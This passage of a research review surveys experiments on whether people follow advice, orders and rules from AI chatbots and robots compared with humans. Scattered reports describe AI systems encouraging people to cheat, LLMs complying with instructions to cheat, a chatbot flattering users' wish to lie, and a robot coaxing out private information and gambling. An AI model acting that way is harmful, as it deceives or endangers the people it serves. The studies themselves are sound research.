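People kept most of the blame for themselves. On a scale from 0 (the participant is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is), people who knew the source gave an average of 28 with a machine adviser and 27 with a human one. So they were as willing to share blame with a machine as with a person, as the prediction of equal influence requires. But blaming the adviser does not seem to have led them to lie. Among people who read machine advice without being told its source, the average was 26 after encouragement to lie and 24 after encouragement to be honest, not a significant difference. People who assigned more responsibility to their adviser also did not report higher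 numbers in the task.

The results on guilt are harder to interpret. Leib and colleagues found that guilt averaged 11.2 out of 100 in the groups that had read encouragement to lie, against 8.2 among people without advice, a difference just short of significance. If the advice were a good excuse, guilt should have been low in those groups. However, the averages include honest people, and more people lied after reading dishonest advice. The excess in reported numbers more than doubled while guilt rose by only about a third, so each lie may have caused less guilt. But honest advice halved average guilt, to 4.1, while hardly changing the reports, which an excuse for lying cannot explain.

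People who found lying more acceptable tended to report higher numbers. Among those who did not know the source of their advice, people who had read a machine's encouragement to lie rated overreporting as more justifiable than people without advice did (41 versus 29). When the researchers adjusted for ratings of how appropriate, common and justifiable lying was, and of who was responsible, the estimated effect of a machine's dishonest advice compared with its honest advice fell from 0.59 points to 0.40. This would mean that changed attitudes account for about a third of the effect. However, everyone gave these ratings after reporting their number, so people may have lied first and adjusted their opinions to fit, as Leib and colleagues acknowledge.

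Another possibility, which the survey could not test, is that some people took the advice as permission from the researchers to lie. The researchers presented the advice themselves, with an introduction saying that it would help participants decide, so some may have concluded that lying was expected or tolerated. That permission would have the same effect whether a person or a machine had written the text, so it could mask a real difference between the two. Advice that reached people from outside the experiment would be a better test of that difference.

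### Whether other people accept the excuse

An excuse is more useful if other people accept it too. In their punishment experiment, Leib and colleagues first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while a charity received 40. Some of them had read advice written by a person or by GPT-4. Then 633 evaluators judged both choices under each kind of advice. Each point an evaluator spent on punishment took three points from the person who had made the choice.

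The evaluators' leniency towards people who followed selfish advice was worth 13 pence on average, at £4 per 100 points. People who chose selfishly despite advice to be generous lost about two points more than selfish people who received no advice.

AI and human advice excused selfishness about equally well, and this estimate is fairly precise. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.34 points less spent on punishment with an AI adviser to 0.30 points more. Human advice reduced this spending by 1.06 points, so AI advice was probably at least 70% as good an excuse. The comparison is more precise than the one in the die-rolling experiment because each evaluator judged every case. Seeing the cases side by side should also have made the source of the advice more noticeable and any difference easier to find.

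The researchers had expected human advice to be the better excuse because they thought people see AI as lacking intentions and so blame it less. The evaluators' ratings of responsibility slightly supported this, but their spending on punishment did not, possibly because they could punish only the person who had made the choice. In a follow-up survey, 34% of those who correctly predicted the punishment results said punishment should focus on this person and not the adviser.

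Some of the leniency toward people who followed selfish advice may be a reward for doing as they were told, rather than an excuse for their selfishness. Evaluators punished selfish people 1.78 points less if they had followed advice than if they had defied it, but they also punished generous people 0.50 points less. The choice they judged was selfish but not dishonest, and evaluators might be less forgiving of a lie.

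In these experiments a machine advises and a person acts. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied the reverse, in which people tell a machine how to report die rolls for them. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to give the machine explicit rules, 50% when they chose examples for it to learn from, and 15% when they only set a dial between accuracy and profit. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of human agents. But the LLMs overwhelmingly obeyed instructions to cheat fully, while about half of the human agents refused. These results show that vague instructions make it easier for people to have a machine lie for them, but the study did not test whether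 people are more or less likely to follow advice to lie when it comes from a machine.

### How far the result reaches

The stakes in the die-rolling experiment were tiny. Always reporting a six, instead of the truth, raised the expected payment from £1.75 to £3, but only one participant in ten received this payment, so the expected gain from lying was 12.5 pence. People therefore had hardly any reason to think about who was advising them. Someone considering a false tax return has more to gain, but also more reason to ask whether the adviser is competent.

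The lie also had no visible victim, since the money came from the researchers. Leib and colleagues defend the task by citing studies in which people who cheat at it are also more likely to dodge fares or miss work without a reason. These studies suggest that the task measures a real tendency to break rules, but they do not show that human and machine advice would still be equally effective if the lie hurt a colleague or a customer.

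Groups of 200 were large enough to detect the effect of dishonest advice but too small to compare advisers precisely. Because the reports varied so much, a difference between two such groups must be about 0.42 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. To detect a difference a quarter as large as the effect of the advice, the researchers would have needed about 1,600 people per group.

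GPT-J is also a weak model by today's standards. Its advice was a single short text, written without knowledge of the reader. A current chatbot could answer objections and adapt its arguments to the person, or it could refuse to recommend lying. When the researchers described the dilemma to the companion chatbot Replika, its first answer was vague. When they asked whether it preferred money or honesty, it replied "money".

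An earlier experiment with an even weaker model had a similar result. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) tested advice from GPT-2 in a two-player task with 1,572 participants. The first player rolled a die and reported a number, and the second saw this report before rolling and reporting too. Both earned money only if their reports matched, and higher numbers earned more. First players reported an average of 4.22 without advice, 4.22 after a machine's appeal to honesty and 4.99 after its encouragement to lie. Human advice had a similar effect, and disclosing the source again made no significant difference. This 0.77-point increase was larger than in the later experiment, perhaps because a high report could also benefit the partner, which makes the lie easier to justify.

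Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the data from the later experiment and obtained the same main results, which also held under alternative methods of analysis. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but a reanalysis doesn't test whether new participants would behave the same way. No one appears to have repeated the die-rolling comparison with new participants and a current chatbot.

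The closest test with a recent model is the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, in which participants had live conversations with ChatGPT-5.5 or a human adviser. The experiment tested generosity rather than lying, and the advisers could recommend what they liked. Participants found the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but gave no more or less to charity after talking to it. The comparison was imperfect because only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, but the donation results were the same when only those participants were considered. Maier and colleagues also cite experiments by Babin and Chauhan (2026) in which human advice led to more generous behaviour in economic games than AI advice did. Human and AI advice may therefore not be equally influential in every moral choice.

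The conversations in the donation experiment suggest one way current chatbots could differ from GPT-J. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it typically suggested far less, which Maier and colleagues attribute to its accommodating the user's point of view. If chatbots also accommodate users who are thinking of lying, they would mostly encourage people who already want to lie. On Leib and colleagues' account, a justification also matters most to these people.

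## Orders and rules from a machine in authority

People can ignore advice, but they are expected to follow orders and rules, and refusing a boss can have bad consequences. A machine's orders therefore work only if people accept that it may tell them what to do. Experiments on whether people accept this have produced conflicting results, and they differ in what the machine told people to do and whether anyone really had to obey.

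### Unethical instructions at work

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, ran four experiments with 1,701 people. Participants consistently adhered less to unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, including in the fourth experiment, where they had a real incentive. This discount on advice that is unethical towards others contrasts with the die-rolling experiments, where a machine's encouragement to lie worked about as well as a person's.

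Lanz and colleagues attribute the gap between the two supervisors to *perceived mind*, the extent to which people believe that something can think, plan and feel. In their first experiment, differences in perceived mind statistically explained part of the gap. This link could be misleading, because a human boss differs from an AI in many other ways. The researchers therefore varied perceived mind directly, between two AI supervisors in the second experiment and between two human supervisors in the third. Because both supervisors in the second experiment were AIs, the machine label could not explain a difference in obedience between them.

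Mind might matter partly because it affects whom people blame. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, people read about real cases in which an AI had done something morally wrong. Those who saw more mind in the AI blamed it more and the company behind it less. Employees may find an unethical instruction easier to follow if they think the boss will take the blame, and a boss without a mind seems harder to blame. However, blaming the adviser did not seem to be why people lied in the die-rolling experiment.

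### Ethical recommendations from an AI supervisor

The discount could be moral resistance, if people object more strongly to unethical instructions when a machine gives them. In that case, they should follow a machine's ethical recommendations as readily as a person's. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, found that people follow the machine's less readily.

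In six experiments, participants imagined working for a company and said how much they would give, walk or volunteer for a good cause. They then read a recommendation from a supervisor, described as either a human manager or an algorithm, and gave a final answer. The recommendation was worded the same way in both cases, so the difference in responses comes from the label. The table gives the weight of advice in five of the experiments.

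| Recommendation | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 416 hours a year for the environment | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Walk 14,000 steps a day for charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Give 5,600 yuan to a team member in hardship | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Give 5,600 yuan towards surgery for a colleague's child | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Volunteer 416 hours a year at a children's home | 0.72 | 0.42 |

In the first four rows, the gap ranges from 0.30 to 0.37 standard deviations. By these weights, someone who had planned to give 1,000 yuan for the child's surgery would end up giving about 4,300 yuan with a human supervisor and 3,200 with an AI.

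The volunteering result in the first row is the least certain. Responses to the AI varied almost three times as much as responses to the human, so a few extreme ratios may have distorted the average. The gap also fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for age, gender and familiarity with AI. But the same pattern appeared in four other scenarios, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

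Together with Lanz and colleagues' results, this suggests that an AI supervisor has less authority in general, whether it recommends doing right or doing wrong. If so, the discount that protects people from a machine's unethical instructions would also weaken its good ones. The inference is not conclusive, because it compares separate studies with different scenarios. Both studies also concern moral behaviour, so people may dislike moral guidance from machines but accept their instructions on everything else. Testing an order with no moral content would help distinguish between these possibilities.

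### Fear of being judged

Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of authority to *evaluation apprehension*, the worry that others will think badly of us. People who fear their boss's opinion have a reason to look generous, and they may care less about an algorithm's opinion. In the experiment about the team member in hardship, participants rated their fear of their supervisor's judgement at an average of 4.25 with a human and 3.83 with an AI, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations.

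The researchers estimate that this difference explains only about a ninth of the gap in compliance in that experiment and about two-fifths in the one about the child's surgery. These figures come from correlations between participants' answers, and having just agreed to give more may have changed how people rated their fear.

Another experiment with 272 people tested the explanation more directly. Everyone imagined receiving a bonus of 10,000 yuan while the company was collecting money after an earthquake. Some read that the supervisor would evaluate everything they said and did, including their donation, while others read that only their work would be evaluated. All then received a recommendation to give 5,600 yuan.

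When the supervisor would evaluate the donation, the weight of advice was 0.72 with a human supervisor and 0.50 with an AI. Without evaluation, the two did not differ significantly, and the reported test statistics imply averages of roughly 0.21 with the human and 0.31 with the AI. Expecting to be judged therefore raised the weight of advice by about 0.5 with a human supervisor and 0.2 with an AI, so people seem to care about a machine's judgement, but less than a human's.

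This is the best evidence for Xu and colleagues' explanation, but people who expected no evaluation hardly followed the recommendation at all, which left less room for a gap between supervisors. The 95% interval for the gap in this group also includes a discount of about 0.1 for the AI, nearly half the gap among people who expected to be evaluated.

### Mind, or only manners?

Xu and colleagues also tested perceived mind as a rival explanation. Participants saw far more mind in the human supervisor than in the AI, but overall perceived mind did not significantly explain the gap in compliance. The supervisor's apparent ability to communicate explained a small part of the gap, but the apparent ability to feel pain, pleasure or fear did not.

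This result does not rule out Lanz and colleagues' explanation, because perceived mind could explain nearly all of the gap or none of it. The whole gap was 0.35, and the 95% interval for the part explained by perceived mind extends from 0.33 in the direction they would predict to 0.02 in the opposite direction.

An experiment with 330 people suggests that a friendlier introduction can make people give more weight to an AI supervisor's advice. Some participants read a first-person greeting from "Archie", while others read a third-person description of "Algorithm CyBer". The weight of advice was 0.62 for Archie, 0.42 for CyBer and 0.72 for a human manager, so the friendly name and short greeting closed two-thirds of the gap. Xu and colleagues recommend this kind of design to companies that want staff to follow ethical guidance. If people discount the AI's advice because they see it as having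 less authority in general, the same greeting would probably also make them more willing to follow unethical instructions, although the experiment did not test this.

They also report that the discount disappeared among people who tend to see human qualities in animals, objects and machines. That claim is weaker, because the estimated discount was 0.30 among people with a low tendency and 0.19 among those with a high one, and the intervals around the two figures overlap heavily. Only the first estimate is significantly different from zero, but that does not show that the two differ from each other.

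### A pointless rule from ChatGPT

Researchers can use an arbitrary rule, which has no moral content, to test whether machines lack authority in general. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested such a rule on 977 Americans recruited through the online research platform Prolific.

In the *coins task*, participants see 20 coins, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappears every second until they press a stop button, and they keep what is left. The screen shows a minus sign, which changes to a plus after 12 seconds. The rule is to press the button only after the sign has changed. Anyone who obeys loses at least 12 coins, or $1.20 of the $2. Breaking the rule has no penalty and hurts nobody. Participants must answer questions about the payments correctly before they can start.

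Half of the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and half that another Prolific user had. Both statements were true, because some Prolific users and ChatGPT had each chosen the rule when asked the same question. In an earlier survey, 28% of 291 Prolific users said they would impose it, and ChatGPT chose to impose it 45 of the 100 times it was asked.

The researchers had predicted that people would obey the human's rule more, but 64.3% obeyed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% obeyed the person's, which works out to 313 people obeying in each group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points lower for ChatGPT to about 6 points higher.

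Suri and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which Halsey recommends for showing that a difference is negligible. They set the margin at 6.7 percentage points, based on their earlier estimate of how much compliance changes when participants know what the experimenter wants. The whole interval for the difference fell within that margin. This result is hard to reconcile with a general loss of authority as large as the one in Xu and colleagues' scenarios.

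This result warrants caution because the human who set the rule was an anonymous stranger with no authority over anyone, so ChatGPT matched a peer rather than a boss. Participants in the human group also agreed only mildly that the rule felt as if it came from a real person, averaging 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.45 in the ChatGPT group.

Compliance in this task may also depend little on who sets the rule. In earlier work, the same team found similar compliance whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, a political opponent or a stranger. People may have obeyed out of habit or respect for rules in general, without thinking much about who set this one. The researchers also paid each participant for only one of four tasks, drawn at random, so obeying the rule cost about 30 cents on average if each task was equally likely to be drawn.

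Still, the result fits Xu and colleagues' account of fear. Nobody watched the participants, and the rule-setter would never learn what they had done. In the earthquake scenario, the human supervisor's advantage also disappeared when the supervisor would not evaluate the donation.

### Feeling close to the rule-setter

Suri and colleagues had expected people to obey ChatGPT less, partly because they would feel less close to it. They measured closeness by having participants adjust the overlap between two circles, one for themselves and one for the other party, from 1 (none) to 11 (almost complete). The average was 5.7 for other Prolific users and 3.9 for ChatGPT.

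Closeness did not significantly predict whether people obeyed in the coins task. Among those who felt relatively close to ChatGPT, 67% obeyed its rule, compared with 62% of those who felt distant. For the human rule, the figures were 66% and 62%.

Closeness to the rule-setter did predict the answers to a second set of questions, in which participants said whether they would obey if a given share of other people obeyed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. These answers could also affect their pay. Each extra point of closeness was associated with about two percentage points more obedience, whoever had set the rule. For instance, when few others disapproved of breaking the rule, 51% of those who felt close to ChatGPT said they would obey it, compared with 37% of those who felt distant.

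Since people felt almost two points further from ChatGPT, this pattern implies a discount of around 3.5 percentage points. In these conditional answers, obedience to ChatGPT was about three points lower than obedience to the person. The difference was not significant, and it disappeared when the researchers took closeness into account. So a small discount may exist even here, hidden by much larger influences on obedience.

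However, closeness may not be the cause, because people who felt close to ChatGPT may simply be more obedient. They were more inclined to think that one should follow rules in such situations, averaging 3.45 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.89 among those who felt distant.

### Electric shocks on a robot's orders

The coins task harms only the person who obeys, and only slightly. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram studied orders to harm somebody else. He told participants that they were teachers in a study of learning and had them give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. In one version, according to The Psychologist, 26 of 40 people continued to the highest level.

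Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, repeated a milder version of Milgram's experiment with either a professor or a humanoid robot giving the orders. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the shock generator had only ten buttons for ethical reasons, ending at a supposed 150 volts, and the researchers screened out volunteers who might recognise the experiment. In each group, 18 of the 20 people pressed all ten buttons. The two who defied the professor stopped at buttons seven and nine, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at button eight.

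The identical totals look like strong evidence that people discount nothing when a machine orders them to hurt someone. But with groups this small, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 20) ≈ 0.095

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±19 percentage points, and a method better suited to small samples gives ±21. True obedience to the robot could therefore be about 20 points lower than obedience to the professor, or higher, up to the maximum of 100%. An experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if obedience fell from 90% to about 50%. Detecting a fall to 80% would take about 200 people per group.

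A ceiling effect is a further problem. In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues had already found 90% obedience to a human with the same shortened procedure. When nearly everyone obeys, a moderately weaker authority may still get most people to the tenth button. A longer series of shocks would make a difference easier to detect.

The participants also knew that they were in a university study, so some of the robot's authority probably came from the scientists behind it. But the experiment does show that most people do not refuse when a robot replaces the professor. Eighteen people were willing to give what they believed were painful shocks because a robot told them to, and the true rate of obedience to the robot is very likely above two-thirds.

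### Dull work

People have obeyed robots less than they obeyed other people when the order was merely unpleasant. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, participants renamed computer files by hand in larger and larger batches, and either a small humanoid robot or a person urged them on whenever they wanted to stop. With a person in charge, 86% kept going until the 80-minute limit, compared with 46% with the robot.

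Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated and extended this line of work and found a smaller gap. 75% of people obeyed under human supervision, and 63% obeyed under the robot. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot.

The table sets these results beside the others in which people actually had to do something.

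| Demand | Obeyed a human | Obeyed a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before taking the coins (Suri and colleagues) | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| Press all ten shock buttons (Grzyb and colleagues) | 90% | 90% |
| Keep renaming files (*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*) | 86% | 46% |
| Do tedious work (Maj and colleagues) | 75% | 63% |

The lower two rows count against the idea that people resist machines only on moral questions, since renaming files isn't a moral question. The Milgram result can't rule out a gap of 12 points, like the one Maj and colleagues found, because a gap that size is well within its margin of error.

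Putting a robot in charge may even reduce its influence. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes an experiment in which a robot called Pepper helped 32 volunteers with memory tasks. Pepper was the experimenter in charge for some volunteers and had a lesser role alongside a human experimenter for others. It was less persuasive when it was in charge. With so few people, this result is only suggestive, but it fits the view that machines lack the standing to give orders and that people may still welcome their help.

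### Imagined obedience and real obedience

An obvious way to reconcile these findings is to distrust those based on hypothetical scenarios. Xu and colleagues' participants all described what they would do in an imaginary job, whereas Suri's participants lost real money and Grzyb's pressed real buttons. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) criticises such scenarios because the supervisor's evaluation doesn't affect actual pay and a single imagined task leaves out the repeated feedback workers get from a real manager.

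People are also poor at predicting whether they or others will obey. When Milgram described his experiment and asked what participants would do, people expected nearly everyone to refuse. The answers in Xu and colleagues' scenarios also look unrealistic, in a way that flatters the participants. Those with a human supervisor moved two-thirds of the way towards volunteering 416 hours a year, or eight hours every weekend. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on such intentions.

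A general exaggeration of this kind would affect responses to both human and AI supervisors, so it would not create a gap between them. The more serious worry is that people responding to a scenario may act on their opinion of machines. Someone who believes that algorithms should not manage people can express that view without consequence by ignoring the algorithm's email. In a real task, money or an awkward silence may matter more to them than that opinion.

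Hypothetical scenarios may inflate the discount, but they cannot be its only source. Lanz and colleagues found it again with real incentives, and it also appeared in people's observed behaviour in the file-renaming experiments.

The results fit somewhat better with the idea that the discount depends on whether anyone is there to judge. The discount appeared when an evaluating supervisor made a request or an experimenter in the room urged people on. It was absent or tiny when people followed a rule or took advice in private, as in the coins task and the die-rolling experiments. The Milgram procedure is an exception, since obedience was equal even though the robot or professor could see every refusal, but its small sample and high obedience rates could have concealed a gap. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so this hypothesis should be tested by giving people the same order with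 and without an observer.

If it is right, the protection people get from discounting an AI's unethical orders is fragile. In the earthquake scenario, people followed the AI's recommendation more when the AI would evaluate them. An AI manager that decides on pay or dismissal would give employees a concrete reason to care about its opinion, and studies with imaginary supervisors cannot reproduce that pressure.

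### Who obeys a machine

Lanz and colleagues found that the size of the discount depended on employees' age and their tendency to comply without dissent. But in the coins task, neither general attitudes to AI nor trust in the rule-setter explained who obeyed.

*When Humans Obey AI* presents the Obedience to AI Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that measures how legitimate people consider an AI's authority and how far they defer to it. The scale was developed and tested in six studies with 972 people. High scorers tended to see AI as more human-like and to think less critically when using it. They also tended to be less agreeable and to score higher on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

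That combination would be odd if obedience were only submission. The researchers propose that people may obey out of conformity or out of a wish to dominate and exploit. In the second case, an AI's directive could be useful to someone who already wants to break a rule. This resembles Leib and colleagues' account of advice as an excuse.

In the last of the six studies, a chatbot running on GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a die-rolling task. Participants who scored higher on the scale cheated more. But exploitative people may cheat more whoever gives the instruction, so the correlation does not prove that deference to the AI caused the cheating. Adding a group with a human experimenter would help show whether the scale predicts obedience to machines in particular or dishonesty in general.

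## Robots that give dangerous directions

People in the robot version of Milgram's experiment thought they were hurting somebody else, but a robot's directions can also endanger the person who follows them. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) at the Georgia Institute of Technology staged a fire alarm and had a robot point people away from the marked exit. They report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier.

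### The staged fire

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a study of 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who were not told the study's purpose. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. On some runs, the robot entered the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

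Meanwhile, artificial smoke filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

The researchers also tested other kinds of robot failure, each with a few people. Computerworld reports the result for a robot that had broken down, and The Daily Dot reports the result for one that pointed to a dark room.

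| What the robot did | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Guided them well, then pointed to the back exit | 13 | All followed |
| Guided them badly, then pointed to the back exit | 13 | All followed |
| Stopped on the way, and an experimenter said it had broken down | 5 | All followed |
| Pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance | 6 | 2 went in, 2 stayed with the robot |

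The remaining five volunteers saw another kind of failure. Of all 42, 95% followed the robot or stood beside it, so apparently only two people, both in the dark-room test, did neither.

The main result is weaker evidence about dangerous advice than it looks, because the back exit was real and the way people had come in was full of smoke, so they might reasonably have thought the robot was directing them to a safer route. But people in real fires sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, which makes it more surprising that everyone went the other way. The dark room is a much clearer case of bad advice, but with only six people, the 95% interval for the share who would walk in runs from about 4% to 78%.

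It is also unclear whether the robot's earlier mistakes reduced people's trust in it. Everyone followed it, so this study has the same ceiling effect as the robot Milgram study. Among people who had seen bad guidance, the true rate of following could be as low as 75%. The result is therefore compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err.

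### Trust in the robot or in the researchers

The volunteers may have followed the robot because they assumed the researchers would keep them safe. Robinette's team considered this, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* They suggested that people may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. A commenter on Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), a blog post about the experiment, proposed that the robot stood in for the person who had first told the volunteers to follow it.

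The volunteers' later explanations do not settle the matter. Most said they followed the robot because it had more information than they did, or because nobody would or could program it to mislead people. The second answer expresses trust in the robot's makers. Unlike a belief that the fire is fake, that trust could carry over to a real fire, because a guide robot in a real tower block would also have a manufacturer and an owner.

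Feeling safe is not enough to make people follow a robot, since they do not follow most readily in computer simulations, where nothing can hurt them. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation in which a robot took people to a meeting room, with or without mistakes, before an emergency began. In one version, a robot then led the way to an exit. In the other, robots at junctions pointed people from one robot to the next. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. The table gives the share who followed the robots.

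| Before and during the emergency | Robot led the way | Robots pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

In other work by the same group, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) let people choose whether to use a robot's guidance in a virtual maze. Mistakes did put people off, at least when the robot led the way. Georgia Tech's account of the staged fire says that people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

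So a sense of safety does not by itself explain how people behaved in the staged fire. Politeness might, because it depends on being in a building with a robot and an experimenter. Urgency might too, and the researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The simulations differ from the staged fire in both respects, so they cannot show which one matters.

A better reply to the objection comes from a test on people who did not know they were in an experiment, and so were not relying on an experimenter to protect them. For a student thesis that Robohub describes, Booth sent a robot to the locked door of a university dormitory, where it asked people to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when the robot was carrying food. Fifteen people suspected it might be a bomb, and 13 of them still let it in. However, these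 people were granting a favour rather than taking directions, and they may have had other motives, as did one woman who let the robot in so she could film it for Snapchat.

Attempts to repeat the evacuation result have been inconclusive. Wagner writes that physical experiments meant to check his laboratory's simulations had "mixed results". He knew of only one other group that had tested a physical evacuation robot on people, and that group's robot influenced about 12% of evacuees. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) filmed 14 people in a physical evacuation, but they aimed to predict how evacuees move.

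Emergencies are hard to stage for research because they must be frightening enough to be believed and safe enough for an ethics board to approve. At a university, word also spreads quickly that the alarm is fake. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) proposes virtual reality headsets as a compromise. It lists people's attitudes to automation and the cause of the emergency among the factors that nobody had yet tested.

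### A robot that guessed at targets

It is debatable how bad the robot's advice was in the staged fire. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* by making the advice random.

Participants controlled a simulated armed drone at 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered and rated their confidence, a robot agreed or disagreed with them. They answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

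The robot disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. When it introduced itself, it told them that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. The researchers never told participants whether an answer was correct. They showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, and asked them to take the task seriously.

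| | First experiment (laboratory) | Second experiment (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Went against their first answer when deciding whether to fire, after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct, after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

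*Study* (2024), UC Merced's press release, says that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds. But the percentages are shares of decisions, so a typical participant changed some answers and kept others when the robot disagreed. The fall in accuracy also applies only to the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. If first answers were equally accurate in the other half, overall accuracy in the laboratory fell from 72% to about 63%.

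The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid robot did not influence people significantly more than the same robot projected on a screen. Online, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 68.9% with a box-like machine that spoke the same lines. They did so in 65.1% of disagreements with a similar machine that showed its verdicts only as text. Conversation therefore seems to have increased the machine's influence slightly, but a human-like body does not seem to have increased it further.

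By the standard of accuracy, people overweighted this advice, because random advice deserves no weight at all. Whether they were being unreasonable is another matter. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that a robot that disagreed so often was faulty. Suppose a person is right with probability *p* and the robot with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They will disagree with probability

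p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

For someone who is right 72% of the time, a perfect robot would disagree on 28% of trials and a guessing robot on 50%. But someone who is only guessing would disagree with any robot half the time. Many participants probably felt close to guessing, since their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 out of 100. In the online experiment, they also rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Given those beliefs, it made sense to change their answers, but they were mistaken to credit the robot with an ability they had never seen it demonstrate.

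Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent also yielded to its advice more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people trusted its competence and were not simply deferring to an authority. But participants rated the robot after the task, so following its advice may have raised their ratings.

Two results suggest that participants did not follow the advice blindly. Participants were more likely to keep their first answer when it was correct, and they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". The second result suggests that people may resist wrong advice to harm somebody more than wrong advice to hold back.

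In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants also tended to side with a family healthcare robot when it contradicted a person's memory. They most often assumed that the person had misremembered or overlooked something.

### A robot that encouraged risk

The fire and drone experiments had no group that did the task without a robot's advice. *The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 students who played a gambling game alone, next to a silent robot, or next to a robot that urged them on.

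The game had 30 virtual balloons. Each pump added a penny to the player's winnings for that balloon, and the player lost those winnings if the balloon burst. The talking robot made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when a player stopped before 50 pumps, and it also spoke when a balloon burst. Players with this robot pumped 1.23 times as much as those who played alone and burst 1.38 times as many balloons. The silent robot had hardly any effect, so the increases came from the talking robot's encouragement.

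This advice was risky, but it was also good. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128, so a player who planned to stop after *n* pumps could expect to win

n × (128 − n) / 128 pence

Stopping after 30 pumps earns a player about 23 pence on average, stopping after 50 earns about 30 pence, and stopping after 64 earns the maximum of 32 pence. Most people stop too early to maximise their earnings, and players encouraged by the robot earned about 1.2 times as much as those who played alone. The experiment shows that a robot can make people take more risk, but not that they would keep following its encouragement if doing so lost them money.

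More worryingly, players with the talking robot did not significantly change their pumping after a balloon burst, while those who played alone pumped about 19% less. Hanoch and colleagues suggest that the robot's encouragement outweighed what players had learned from the burst. But players with the silent robot did not significantly cut back either, so the encouragement may not be the reason.

*Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that was closer to a con. A humanoid robot asked people private questions, gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt, and then tried to persuade them to gamble the money they had won. People tended to disclose sensitive information, follow its suggestions and gamble.

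### What happens when a person gives the same directions

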